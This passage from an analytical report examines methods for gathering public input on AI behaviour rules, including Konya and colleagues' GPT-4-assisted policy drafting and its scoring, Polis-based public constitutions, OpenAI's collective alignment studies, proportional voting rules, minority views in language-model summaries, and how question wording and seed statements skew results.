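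The three runs cost between $9,544 and $12,000. Konya and colleagues contrast this with citizens' assemblies, which can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The comparison somewhat favors their process, because their figures cover only recruiting participants and leave out the time of the team and of the experts, whom the team found through personal networks.

### How GPT-4 turned answers into clauses

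For each question that asked for rules, the team's software scored each answer by its lowest agreement rate in any demographic group, a measure called max-min agreement, and picked the answers with the highest scores. In one prompt, GPT-4 summarized the ideas in those answers. In a second, it used the summary, the answers and two sample clauses to write new clauses.

GPT-4 then searched for the answer that best supported each clause and estimated how strongly that answer implied it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team calls this entailment. The clause's justification score is:

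Justification = entailment × max-min agreement of the supporting answer

In the team's example, GPT-4 wrote a clause under which the AI should link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The supporting answer had a max-min agreement of 0.6, and GPT-4 rated the entailment at 0.8, so the score was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

But the answer applied only when a user clearly intended to use vaccine information to make a decision about their health, and it didn't mention links or peer-reviewed studies. When GPT-4 wrote the clause, it dropped the condition and added those details. The one-fifth discount for these changes was a subjective estimate, also made by GPT-4, and it may not be large enough.

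A score of 0.48 also doesn't mean that 48% of people support the clause. A clause that follows completely from an answer with 48% agreement would get the same score. The score uses only the best supporting answer, so if ten popular answers support a clause, nine of them don't affect its score. The score is a reasonable way to sort a long list, which is how the team used it.

GPT-4 typically generated 30 to 40 clauses. The facilitators read them in order of score, along with the supporting answers, and chose 7 to 15 that were diverse, coherent and well justified.

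The contradictions among the public's answers disappeared at some point in these steps. The final vaccine policy has the AI present a range of evidence when there is no medical consensus, although the answer telling it to "steer clear" of the topic had been just as popular as answers asking for both sides. Someone had to choose between these two approaches, but the participants never voted on that choice.

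### A clause the doctors added

The initial medical policy had a clause telling the AI to "provide potential options based on scientific research from trusted sources". Nothing in the draft defined a trusted source. Doctors who reviewed it pointed out that medicine has a rough hierarchy of evidence, and the team added a clause that ranks sources from most to least trustworthy:

1. Guidelines from medical societies
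2. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies
3. Single randomized trials
4. Observational studies
5. Doctors' opinions

The clause kept the original phrase about trusted sources but became much stricter. Under the revised clause, the AI should not give a diagnosis or treatment advice in response to general medical questions, but should offer a diverse range of information "based on scientific research from trusted sources", with links.

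In the final vote, 64% supported the ranking and 63% supported the clause on general questions, the two lowest figures among the eleven medical clauses. Some voters may not have known what a meta-analysis is, and others may have disliked that doctors' opinions were ranked last. The same ranking got 73% support in the vaccine policy, where it followed a sentence about referring to trusted, accredited sources.

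The doctors' edit was still an improvement, because an AI can't follow a rule about trusted sources without knowing which ones to trust. A developer who relied on vote share alone would drop the ranking and keep the clause on promoting a healthy lifestyle, which had 80% support but would change little.

### Support for the three policies

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccine information |
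|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Recruitment cost | $12,000 | $9,651 | $9,544 |
| Support for the whole policy | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Lowest support in any group | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Support for individual clauses | 63–81% | 76–94% | 64–95% |

Konya and colleagues chose vaccines to test whether the process would work on a politically divisive topic. Republicans were the least supportive group, but 72% of them backed the policy, compared with 87% of Democrats. On medical advice, support was lowest among women, Black participants, non-religious participants, and people with no more than a high school education, at 70% in each group. Among men, it was 80%.

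The team used only groups with at least 100 participants. A group of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the lowest figure in each column could be off by several points.

They also had GPT-4 compare every clause with every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found no conflicts, but it classified 73% to 87% of the pairs as unrelated. A rule about citing medical journals, for example, is unlikely to conflict with the Declaration.

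### One policy and no alternative

Participants in the final dialogue could support the policy, reject it or say they were unsure, but they couldn't choose a different one. Anyone who thinks an AI should have some rules about medical advice might support almost any sensible draft, so 75% support doesn't show that the public prefers this policy to others.

It would have been useful to show half of the 1,000 voters a policy that GPT-4 wrote from the topic alone, for comparison. The abortion pilot by Fish and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, and a slate from a single prompt scored nearly as well as the one from the full algorithm. A policy written from the topic alone could have scored nearly as well here too.

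People can also support a whole policy without supporting every rule in it. If 75% backed the medical policy and 63% backed the clause against treatment advice, at least 12% of participants backed the policy but not that clause. The team published the votes on every clause, so a developer can at least see where this happened.

Before and after people rated the policy's clauses, the team asked whether they supported the policy as a whole. Support rose every time, and the team presents this as basic evidence of deliberation. Rating the clauses may well have helped people understand the policy, but someone who had just approved ten clauses might also have felt inconsistent rejecting the whole. The study had no control group to separate these explanations. The team could have asked a random half of the voters to read the clauses without rating them. If support had risen just as much in that group,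 the ratings themselves couldn't have been the cause. The discussion guide puts the overall vote after the clause ratings, so the published figures are probably the higher, post-rating ones.

### Agreement on wording and disagreement on cases

Suppose a parent asks the assistant how much ibuprofen to give a child with a fever. One clause of the medical policy is that the assistant should offer basic first aid for minor symptoms. Another is that it should not give treatment advice in response to general medical questions. A third is that it should ask whether the situation is life-threatening if that is unclear. People who voted for all three clauses could still disagree about whether the assistant should suggest a dose.

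The vaccine policy has a more serious gap. Its clause on conflicting information applies when "medical consensus is absent", but people who disagree about vaccines often disagree about whether one exists. Someone who believes that childhood vaccines cause autism may think there is no consensus, while a pediatrician would say there is. Both could vote for the clause and expect opposite answers from the AI. The developer would then have to decide when consensus exists, which is most of the original dispute.

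OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets a useful standard. A reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the rules. Many of the public's clauses wouldn't meet this standard. Konya and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which several people interpret a policy in various cases and researchers measure how often they disagree. Voters could also see sample responses next to each clause, so they would know what they were voting for.

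The agreement still has some value. The rule "Do not diagnose fatal conditions" is fairly specific, apart from its exception for emergencies, and 72% supported it. For the broader clauses, the votes mostly show which principles a developer could cite without much opposition.

### Who took part

The team recruited participants through Prolific and balanced the sample on some demographics, but it was skewed on others. Only 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of US adults in the census. About 40% had no religion, compared with 24% of the public.

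Seven percent of 1,000 voters is about 70 people, fewer than the 100 the team required for a separate group, so the team reported race as White, Black and other. The claim that each policy had at least 70% support in every group therefore doesn't cover Hispanic Americans, who make up almost a fifth of the adult population.

The skew in attitudes to AI probably mattered more. In a Pew survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 26% of the people who voted on the medical policy were. Support for that policy was 87% among the more excited voters and 54% among the more concerned. Weighting the answers to match Pew's figures lowers overall support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues similarly estimate that true support could be as much as 10% lower if attitude to AI is the only thing that needs correcting.

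Two-thirds is still a comfortable majority, but if the groupings had included concern about AI, the lowest group support for the medical policy would have been 54% instead of 70%. People who worry about AI were probably also underrepresented when participants proposed the rules, and weighting the final vote can't add clauses they would have suggested.

### The limits the team listed

Konya and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and list eight limitations, with possible remedies.

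| Limitation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The public has to learn about the issue quickly | A longer process, questions to experts, or a chatbot that tailors the briefing |
| Participants need to be online and comfortable with technology | Local support, messaging apps and voice calls |
| The process suits short guidelines better than long technical policies | Separate runs on parts of the policy, then a step to reconcile them |
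| The wording is often too loose to implement | More dialogues on definitions, edge cases and loopholes |
| Facilitators make many important decisions | Standard procedures, automation, oversight and transparency |
| The process can't settle questions on which there is no consensus | A different score, such as a simple count of approvals |
| Participants don't get to know each other | More personal formats, though the team thinks anonymity reduces bias |
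| Nothing measures the quality of the policy | Checks for contradictions and ambiguity |

The facilitators' influence is probably the most serious problem because it affects every stage. Facilitators write the briefing and the questions, select the clauses and the experts, decide how to respond to feedback, and choose the arguments in the citizens' statement. Automating some of these steps would make them more consistent, but the decisions would then depend on a language model and whoever writes its prompts. Publishing each rejected clause with a reason would take little work and would let outsiders check the choices.

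The remedy for missing consensus also has a drawback. In the invented example, a simple count of approvals would decide, by 63 to 27, whether the assistant should answer medical questions. That is ordinary majority rule, which bridging was supposed to improve on.

### Voting on goals instead of rules

People who vote on a rule express both what they want and what they expect the rule to do. Two people may both want a user in a mental health crisis to survive but disagree about whether an AI should immediately recommend a hotline. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried to separate goals from expectations by having the public vote on objectives and mental health experts write rules to achieve them.

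About 300 people suggested good outcomes, bad outcomes and values for three kinds of conversation about mental health. GPT-4 turned the answers with the highest max-min agreement into objectives, which around seven experts refined and another 300 people voted on. The team kept every objective with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in each group, thresholds it calls "somewhat arbitrary". This time the groups included people with different attitudes to AI.

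The finished sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support overall, and 92% to 96% in the least supportive group. The team compares this with 76% support for a mental health policy from the 2023 process. The 2023 medical policy's one clause on mental health crises also had 76% support. If the team means that clause, it is comparing whole sets of objectives with a single rule.

The team suspects that support rose because disagreements about what works no longer reduced it. That is plausible, but goals are also harder to oppose. One objective was for the user to feel "validated and reassured", and another was for the user not to develop a clinically inaccurate perception of mental health. Few people would reject either, yet they conflict when a user is attached to a false belief about their own condition. The experts then have to decide which goal comes first, so they make some of the value judgments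 that the method was supposed to leave to the public. Participants did rank the objectives, but the team's scoring formula weights them equally.

The experts wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation. They then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. GPT-4o graded how well a response followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and the response's score was:

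Score = Σ (grade × weight) / Σ weight

Each score is a sum over all the rules that apply to the conversation. For 65 responses, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well the responses served the objectives. This is good for an automatic grader, although the sample is small. It shows that the rules capture how experts understand the objectives, but not that the public understands them the same way, because the public never rated the responses.

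The sample had some of the same skews as in 2023. Only 6% of participants were Hispanic, and 19% were more concerned than excited about AI, an even lower share than in 2023.

### A Polis vote on rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used Polis to draft a public constitution for a chatbot. Earlier that year, CIP had created Alignment Assemblies, a program to find ways for the public to shape AI. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each. The organizers invited only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because participants in pilots without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

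Moderation left 275 statements. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, and the organizers kept the statements that passed a threshold of agreement in both. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form Anthropic's training method uses, "Choose the response that is more X". Nobody voted on these rewritten principles, whereas participants in Konya and colleagues' study voted on the final wording of the policies.

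The public agreed on most statements, and about half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public constitution differed mainly in placing more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The threshold also excluded some statements on which people disagreed. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The public constitution therefore contains no rule for resolving conflicts between these values, although a model still has to act one way or the other when they arise.

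Other consultations reached people outside the United States. vTaiwan and the British think tank Chatham House used one of OpenAI's ten grants to run Recursive Public, which adapted vTaiwan's methods to questions about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project later started Global Dialogues, a series of Remesh sessions on AI with participants from dozens of countries. These sessions track opinions over time but don't end with a vote on a draft policy.

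### OpenAI's comparison with its own rules

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project started from the company's existing rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive topics. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

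People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Spec.

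OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that participants would want the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

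Participants didn't vote on the proposals from either method. OpenAI acknowledges this and says researchers would need to go back and ask people whether its interpretation was right. This omission is important because someone can prefer one response to another for many reasons and still reject the general rule that a researcher infers from the choice. Konya and colleagues' final vote is designed to catch this kind of mistake.

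### What developers did with the results

When Konya and colleagues published their three policies, they left applying the process to real AI systems for future work. The public constitution had a more direct effect. Anthropic trained a small research model on it. In 2024, Anthropic also added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and credited the public exercise. This is one principle out of a long list, but it clearly links public votes to a commercial product. Anthropic has since published a new constitution, so the Claude 3 addition doesn't show what shapes its current models.

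In February 2025, OpenAI reported that early findings from pilot studies with around 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to its Model Spec. Its collective alignment project, published that August, led to further changes. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's results, gives one example. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains the new wording.

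That change made an existing permission clearer. OpenAI was more cautious when participants wanted something its rules prohibited. Many favored political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI kept its ban because of the risk of targeting people on a massive scale. Its argument was reasonable, since participants had ranked responses to individual prompts without necessarily considering the wider effects on society. A persuasive letter that may look harmless on its own could affect an election if a million people received personalized versions. But participants had no chance to consider that argument and vote again, as they could have in a collective dialogue.

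A large share of participants also supported letting consenting adults generate erotica. OpenAI said this matched its intentions but needed more research and safeguards. Its CEO, Sam Altman, announced the feature in October 2025, but it ran into technical problems during testing. By March 2026, the company still hadn't released it and was retreating from it to concentrate on business customers, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026).

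In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made many changes to the Model Spec based on public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". It didn't say how many changes came from those efforts and how many from feedback forms or public criticism. Staff from across the company approve the final text, so public input remains advisory.

Even an adopted rule may not change what a model does right away. OpenAI says training can lag behind the Spec and its models don't yet fully follow it, although its own tests show improvement over time. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how well companies' models followed their published rules, with a model from the same company judging compliance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, the subject of the rule OpenAI reworded after consulting the public.

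## What happens to minority views

The ten people in group C of the invented example want an AI assistant to answer medical questions in line with the user's faith. Five things could keep a developer from ever hearing this:

1. The organizers don't recruit anyone from C.
2. Moderators remove C's statement, or the platform hardly shows it to anyone.
3. The method doesn't recognize C as a group.
4. C is too small to earn a place on the slate.
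5. A language model leaves C's view out when it summarizes the results.

A safeguard at one stage doesn't prevent minority views from being lost at another. Even the fairest voting rule can't represent people who never took part, such as the people worried about AI who were underrepresented in Konya and colleagues' samples. Early losses are also the hardest to notice, because the data contain no record of people nobody recruited, whereas anyone with the vote matrix can see that a summary omits T ("answer in line with the user's faith").

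### Losses before the count

Small and colleagues have seen Polis moderators remove "perfectly reasonable positions" that challenged the assumptions behind the question. In a consultation on how an assistant should give medical advice, for example, someone might write that companies shouldn't build medical assistants at all. A moderator could remove this comment as off topic, even though the organizer may need to know how many people agree with it.

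Removing duplicates carries a similar risk, because the moderator decides which wording to keep. Small and colleagues expect this to hurt marginalized communities most, because their members may express themselves in ways that don't resonate with moderators.

They concluded that moderators should remove only abusive statements and leave the rest to routing. But routing favors popular statements, and in the earlier calculation it almost never picked T. Participants may also tire of rephrasings of one popular idea and leave before they reach a rarer topic. Small and colleagues suggest using language models to recognize similar statements, so that routing can spread votes over more topics. Without a change like this, C's statement could stay on the platform under lighter moderation but get few votes.

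### A veto or a share

Bridging gives a minority a veto, and proportional rules give it a share of the slate. A plain summary by a language model guarantees neither. The table shows how this affects C's ten members if they act alone.

| Method | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging score, with C as its own group | Hold down the score of a statement they dislike | Get T selected, because A and B reject it |
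| Bridging score, with C merged into B | Lower the combined group's score a little | Stop a statement that the rest of B likes |
| Proportional veto over 20 statements | Block one statement if all ten rank it last | Block a second statement or get T selected |
| Proportional slate of ten | Get T on the slate | Keep other statements off it |
| Summary by a language model | Nothing with certainty | Point to a rule that the summary broke |

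Anthropic used the Polis score for its public constitution partly because the score helps protect against the "tyranny of the majority". However, with only two opinion groups, a smaller minority within one of them could block a statement only if much of the rest of that group also objected.

The proportional veto protects every possible set of people, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* points out, so it doesn't depend on anyone finding the right groups. But a tenth of the participants can rule out only about a tenth of the statements, so C couldn't block any if there were only five statements.

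A minority can use a veto to stop a majority's rule, but not to get its own view adopted. If C keeps U ("say how sure it is") out of the policy, T still has a bridging score of zero, and C may like the developer's existing choice even less than it likes U.

*Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example of the same problem. A group of 60 people and a group of 40 choose ten statements from a list of 27. The 60 approve of 17 statements. The 40 approve of the other ten and oppose seven of the 17. If the organizer ranks statements by approvals minus disapprovals, those seven are left out, but the larger group's other ten statements fill all ten places, so 40% of the participants get none of the statements they approve of.

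In strict proportion, the 40 would get four places. It is debatable whether they should still get all four after blocking seven statements, and Kraiczy and colleagues model both answers. In one model, keeping a bad statement out is worth as much to a person as getting a good one in, so a group that blocks a lot may get fewer places. This can be unfair to a group that uses up its influence blocking statements that had no chance of winning. The other model keeps the two rights separate, but supporters need more influence to get a statement in if others oppose it. The 40 could keep their four places because the larger group is neutral about their statements. C would have little chance of getting T in if the 90 people who don't approve of it actively opposed it.

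A result can protect a minority by including items it wants or by limiting items it objects to, and the better choice depends on what the result is for. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) contrasts a buffet with a department's code for supervising PhD students. Guests can ignore dishes they dislike, so it's enough for everyone to find something they want. Everyone in the department has to follow the whole code, so it may matter more that no group faces too many rules it strongly objects to. For this case, the paper defines a veto that limits how many disliked items a set can contain, and proves that a set meeting this limit always exists.

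When a slate only informs a developer, supporters of P ("answer directly and cite sources") lose nothing if T appears next to it. A policy is different because its rules bind everyone. Aziz and colleagues also warn that when people are polarized, proportional shares can force contradictory points into a joint statement, as would happen if a policy had to include both P and R ("decline and refer to a doctor"). So it makes sense to use proportional shares to report what people think and vetoes to choose the rules in a policy.

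### Majority approval of AI responses

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) measured how often a simple majority overrides a minority that has a fair claim to a veto. One of their datasets covers 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-generated responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable.

Accepting every response that at least half the people approved of let through, in 50 of the 319 cases, a response that a minority could have blocked under a proportional veto. When only the veto was used, 52 cases had an accepted response that fewer than half the people approved of, because its opponents were too divided to block it.

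The proposed solution, which provably avoids both problems, divides the number of objectors by the number of people who approve of the response, rather than by the whole population. Ten objectors facing 90 supporters can block about 11% of the options, close to their 10% share of the population. Thirty facing 70 can block 43%, and half the population can block everything.

With only four responses per prompt, a group needs more than a quarter of the participants to block even the response it likes least. The 50 cases therefore involve fairly large minorities, and the test can't show how a group like C would fare. It does show that overriding people is often unnecessary, since everyone approved of at least one response in 175 cases.

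The usual voting rules also differ in how well they respect minorities. On all six topics in the simulated votes from *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, choosing the statement with the most first-place votes gave groups a stronger case for blocking the winner, on average, than choosing a statement at random. The Borda count, which gives a statement more points the higher each person ranks it, did best among the standard rules, so it would be an easy improvement for an organizer who doesn't want to explain vetoes to participants.

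### What language models leave out

An organizer can also skip the voting and ask a language model to summarize what people wrote. DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing such summaries, contains opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions, including tariffs, refugees, tipping and how AI has changed their lives. Another 4,500 people judged summaries of these opinions on how well each represented their own views, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

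The researchers used these judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary on a scale from 0 to 1. They used it to grade 18 language models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models' average scores were close together, from 0.55 to 0.62. Giving a model more opinions improved its summaries only up to about 100 opinions.

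To study minority views, the team collected 1,000 new opinions from people in the US on each of two questions, tariffs and how AI has changed their lives. It defined minority views in two ways. First, it asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Second, it used software to find opinions that were statistically unusual among those on the same side of the tariff question, or on the same topic within the AI question. The table shows how much lower these opinions scored on representation than the rest.

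| Opinions compared with the rest | Tariffs | How AI has changed my life |
|---|---|---|
| From people who thought they were in a minority | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Statistically unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Picked at random | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

The random groups were the same size as the groups of unusual opinions, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. The team repeated the statistical test on all ten questions, with 300 opinions each, and the average gap was again about 0.04. The average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for each of the 18 models, so choosing a different model would hardly have helped.

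The two kinds of minority, people who gave unusual answers and people who thought they held a minority view, overlapped by less than 10%. One participant used AI to help ferment kombucha, which was unusual, but didn't consider this a minority view. Another thought they were in a minority because they weren't sure whether the tariffs would help or hurt, although many others had written something similar. A consultation that looks for only one kind of minority will therefore miss most of the other.

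The largest gap, 0.08, is about as big as the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. But DeliberationJudge's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings of how well a summary represented them. Averaging over hundreds of opinions mostly cancels out random errors, but not systematic ones. A model trained on few unusual opinions might consistently score them too low, and comparing with random groups can't rule this out because they contain mostly ordinary opinions.

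Even an accurate gap doesn't prove that the summaries were unfair. A short summary can't mention everything, and some omissions, such as the kombucha, matter little. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tests summaries of political news against two standards, balanced coverage of every side and coverage in proportion to the input. In the invented example, C would get a third of the summary under the first standard and a tenth under the second. The DeliberationBank results show that minorities got less than other people, but not whether they got less than their share.

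Using two of the models, the team also checked whether opinions near the start or end of the input were better represented, and found no consistent effect. Order may still matter in other material. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that summaries of debates can underrepresent people depending on when they speak. It proposes checking summaries speaker by speaker for people left out and views attributed to the wrong person.

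### Keeping minority views in the summary

One remedy is to summarize each opinion group separately. In Small and colleagues' tests on the Bowling Green conversation, an early summary based on total votes mentioned "polarizing views on select issues" without specifying who believed what. A later one, from a model that could take in the whole conversation and each group's votes, reported that one group largely supported LGBTQ rights and marijuana legalization and the other largely opposed them. The later summary is far more useful, though the larger input may explain some of the improvement. Like bridging, this approach helps only the groups that Polis finds, so a summary could still leave out the views of someone who disagreed with most of their own group.

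Small and colleagues suggest another approach that avoids that problem. A language model scores how well a draft summary represents each comment, and an editor reviews the comments with the lowest scores. These would probably include T, but also many jokes and comments about kombucha, so a person has to decide what belongs in the summary. Small and colleagues also propose showing participants a summary of their own group's view and asking whether it is right. This check is better because it doesn't rely on a model to judge another model's work.

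Organizers can also report disagreement separately. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that a different prompt could make the Habermas Machine describe where people disagree instead of writing a consensus statement. But people who are invited to dissent expect a response. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that AI-generated counterarguments made junior members of small groups more satisfied and less marginalized. It also warns that minority members can be worse off when the rest of the group ignores the intervention. A developer that publishes a list of dissenting views should probably say what it did about them.

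Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, use a formula to combine conflicting views instead of leaving this to the model that writes the summary. In their test on film reviews, one model recorded whether each critic liked the plot, the script, the performances and so on. The formula then found the overall description closest to all the reviews, and a second model put it into words. GPT-5 and one other model handled disagreement reasonably well without the formula, but some other models did much worse. With the formula, the results were consistently good across models.

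This makes the decision easier to inspect, but not necessarily fairer. Suppose 60 critics like the plot and 40 don't, and the formula adds up the disagreements. Calling the plot good contradicts 40 reviews and calling it bad contradicts 60, so the majority wins. The method also starts from a fixed list of aspects. If nobody put religion on the list for a medical consultation, the formula would leave out C's view. A proportional voting rule would be better than a sum for that step.

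Proportional rules can also help audit a finished summary. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) treats the original texts as voters and a ten-statement summary as the committee they elected. It divides the credit for each selected statement among the texts that support it, and a text with less than an even share may be underrepresented. In a test on a summary that people had already judged unbalanced, the low shares mostly matched the topics it had neglected. Software estimated which texts supported which statements, and some of its matches were odd, so low shares justify a closer look but don't prove bias.

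None of these remedies helps people who never took part, but organizers can set quotas to include them. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), which is about misleading posts on social media, suggests guaranteeing at-risk groups places on decision-making panels. It also suggests letting a platform act on a post that harms a particular group if a majority of that group and at least 25% of everyone want it to. Unlike a veto, this would allow a minority to get something done without majority support. T, with 10% support, would still fall short of the 25% requirement.

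For a consultation on AI, the most practical combination is probably a recruitment quota, a proportional slate published next to the summary, and a list of the statements that the summary represents worst. Readers could then see what the summary left out without trusting the model that wrote it.

### Which minority views should count

Some minority views arguably shouldn't influence an AI's rules at all. Suppose C's members wanted the assistant to refuse to help people of another religion. On a slate of ten, balanced justified representation would give this statement a place, just as it does for T, because the rule counts supporters regardless of what they support. If the developer accommodated every statement on the slate, 10% of the public could stop the assistant from helping people they dislike.

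When such statements are abusive, there is a case for removing them before anyone votes. Small and colleagues argue that hate speech keeps other people from participating fully, so allowing it gives one minority a voice but silences others. But moderators can easily misuse the power to remove statements, as the moderators who deleted reasonable positions did. Removing a view also hides how common it is, which a developer may need to know.

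A better answer is to let people express the view and count it, but reject any rule that would violate someone's rights, whether 10% or 90% of people voted for it. This protects minorities more reliably than any of the voting methods, because their right to equal treatment doesn't depend on how many of them there are or whether any of them took part in the consultation.

Rights settle only some of the questions, though. P, R and T don't clearly violate anyone's rights, so a developer would still need a way to choose among them. Rights can also conflict, for example when one person's free expression threatens another's safety. Governments have courts to resolve such conflicts. If an AI company interprets the limits itself, it can use them to reject public input it finds inconvenient.

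Rights also can't settle disputes about facts. A minority that believes childhood vaccines cause autism has a right to say so, but neither that right nor majority support would be a reason for an AI to agree. The developer can still take the group's other concerns seriously. Its members may want the assistant to show its sources or explain how researchers test vaccines for safety, and the assistant can do both without endorsing the false claim.

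Sometimes a minority can get what it wants without imposing it on anyone else. The 90 people who rejected T were voting on how the assistant should treat every user with a faith. Many of them might accept a setting that gives religious answers only to users who ask for them. The organizer can't tell from the votes on T whether they would, and would have to ask them.

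## How wording, seeding and manipulation change results

The organizers of the invented consultation reported 10% support for T ("answer in line with the user's faith"). If they had asked about an optional setting for religious answers instead, they might have reported broad support without any change in people's views.

### Questions and briefings

Survey researchers have long known that wording affects answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review this work for developers who train AI systems on human ratings. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Answers also change a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option, because without it some people give opinions they don't have. Polis lets people pass, but Remesh asks them to agree or disagree, so some of its votes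 may come from people with no view.

Few studies have directly tested how wording affects answers to questions about AI behavior, but there is indirect evidence that some ratings are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two existing datasets. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. For 18.6% of prompts, it also reversed the majority's view of whether the prompt was harmful. Removing anyone from a small panel would change some majorities, but the team found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction and wasn't just noise.

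Asking about principles can also give different results from asking about examples. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who rated the importance of seven qualities of AI responses in a survey, then rated real responses. In the survey, "values" came last, with an average of 54 out of 100, and helpfulness came first with 90. When people explained why they picked a response, values rose to 67 and fifth place, while helpfulness fell to 83. The study's design explains some of this, since about 60% of the conversations were about people's values or a controversial issue, and participants could mark a reason as not applicable.

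People's general priorities also didn't predict well which concrete features they rewarded. Their specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, but their ranking of the seven qualities didn't predict this. An organizer who wants usable rules should therefore probably ask people what was wrong with a particular answer as well as what matters to them in general.

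Examples also influence people's judgments, though. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested how people judge chatbots that refuse or comply with requests. The type of response people saw explained about 22% of the variation in their ethical judgments, compared with 0.04% for the user's intent. Seeing a sample response next to each policy clause would help voters understand the clause better, but the choice of sample could sway them. Researchers could measure this effect by showing different samples to different voters.

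The same approach works for the wording of a clause. If 1,000 people vote and a random half see a second version, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, and the organizer doesn't have to recruit anyone else. Briefings need testing too, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a suitable design, with questions about responsibility, human control and safety testing before and after people read a packet about AI. Organizers could run a small version before a consultation to see which way their briefing shifts opinions.

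None of these tests would detect when people each use a word consistently but mean different things by it. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both could vote for a clause about being helpful every time they saw it.

### Seed statements and missing context

Organizers write the first few statements on Polis, and the smoothing in its scoring formula gives those statements an advantage even if nobody prefers them. Suppose a seed statement has 100 votes in each of two opinion groups, with 80% agreement in both. Its group-informed consensus score is (81/102)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.63. If a participant's statement arrives late and gets only five votes in each group, also with 80% agreement, it scores (5/7)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.51. The seed statement could fall to 72% agreement in both groups and still tie with it.

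Seeds also affect which groups Polis finds first. If every seed in a medical consultation were about caution, the early map would group people by their views on caution. C would not appear until somebody wrote a statement like T and enough people voted on it.

Published studies of Polis don't seem to have compared how seeds and participants' statements fare, so the size of these effects in real conversations is unknown. An organizer could easily measure them by preparing 20 statements, picking ten at random as seeds, and adding the other ten a few days later. Organizers could test the effects of moderation in a similar way by releasing a random sample of rejected statements for voting.

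Short statements also lose their context. One person might agree with S ("always say it is not a doctor") while imagining a question about chemotherapy, and another might reject it while imagining a question about a cold. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that voting on such isolated texts produces "illusions of consensus". Connor exchanged emails with Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. De la Rive Box saw no meaningful connection between the statements Polis presented as consensus and doubted that "consensus" was the right word.

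This is one organizer's experience of one conversation, but the complaint has a clear basis, because Polis groups people by their votes and doesn't check whether the winning statements fit together. Organizers can reduce the problem by attaching a specific situation to each statement and by calling the result a list of widely accepted statements.

### Near-copies of one view

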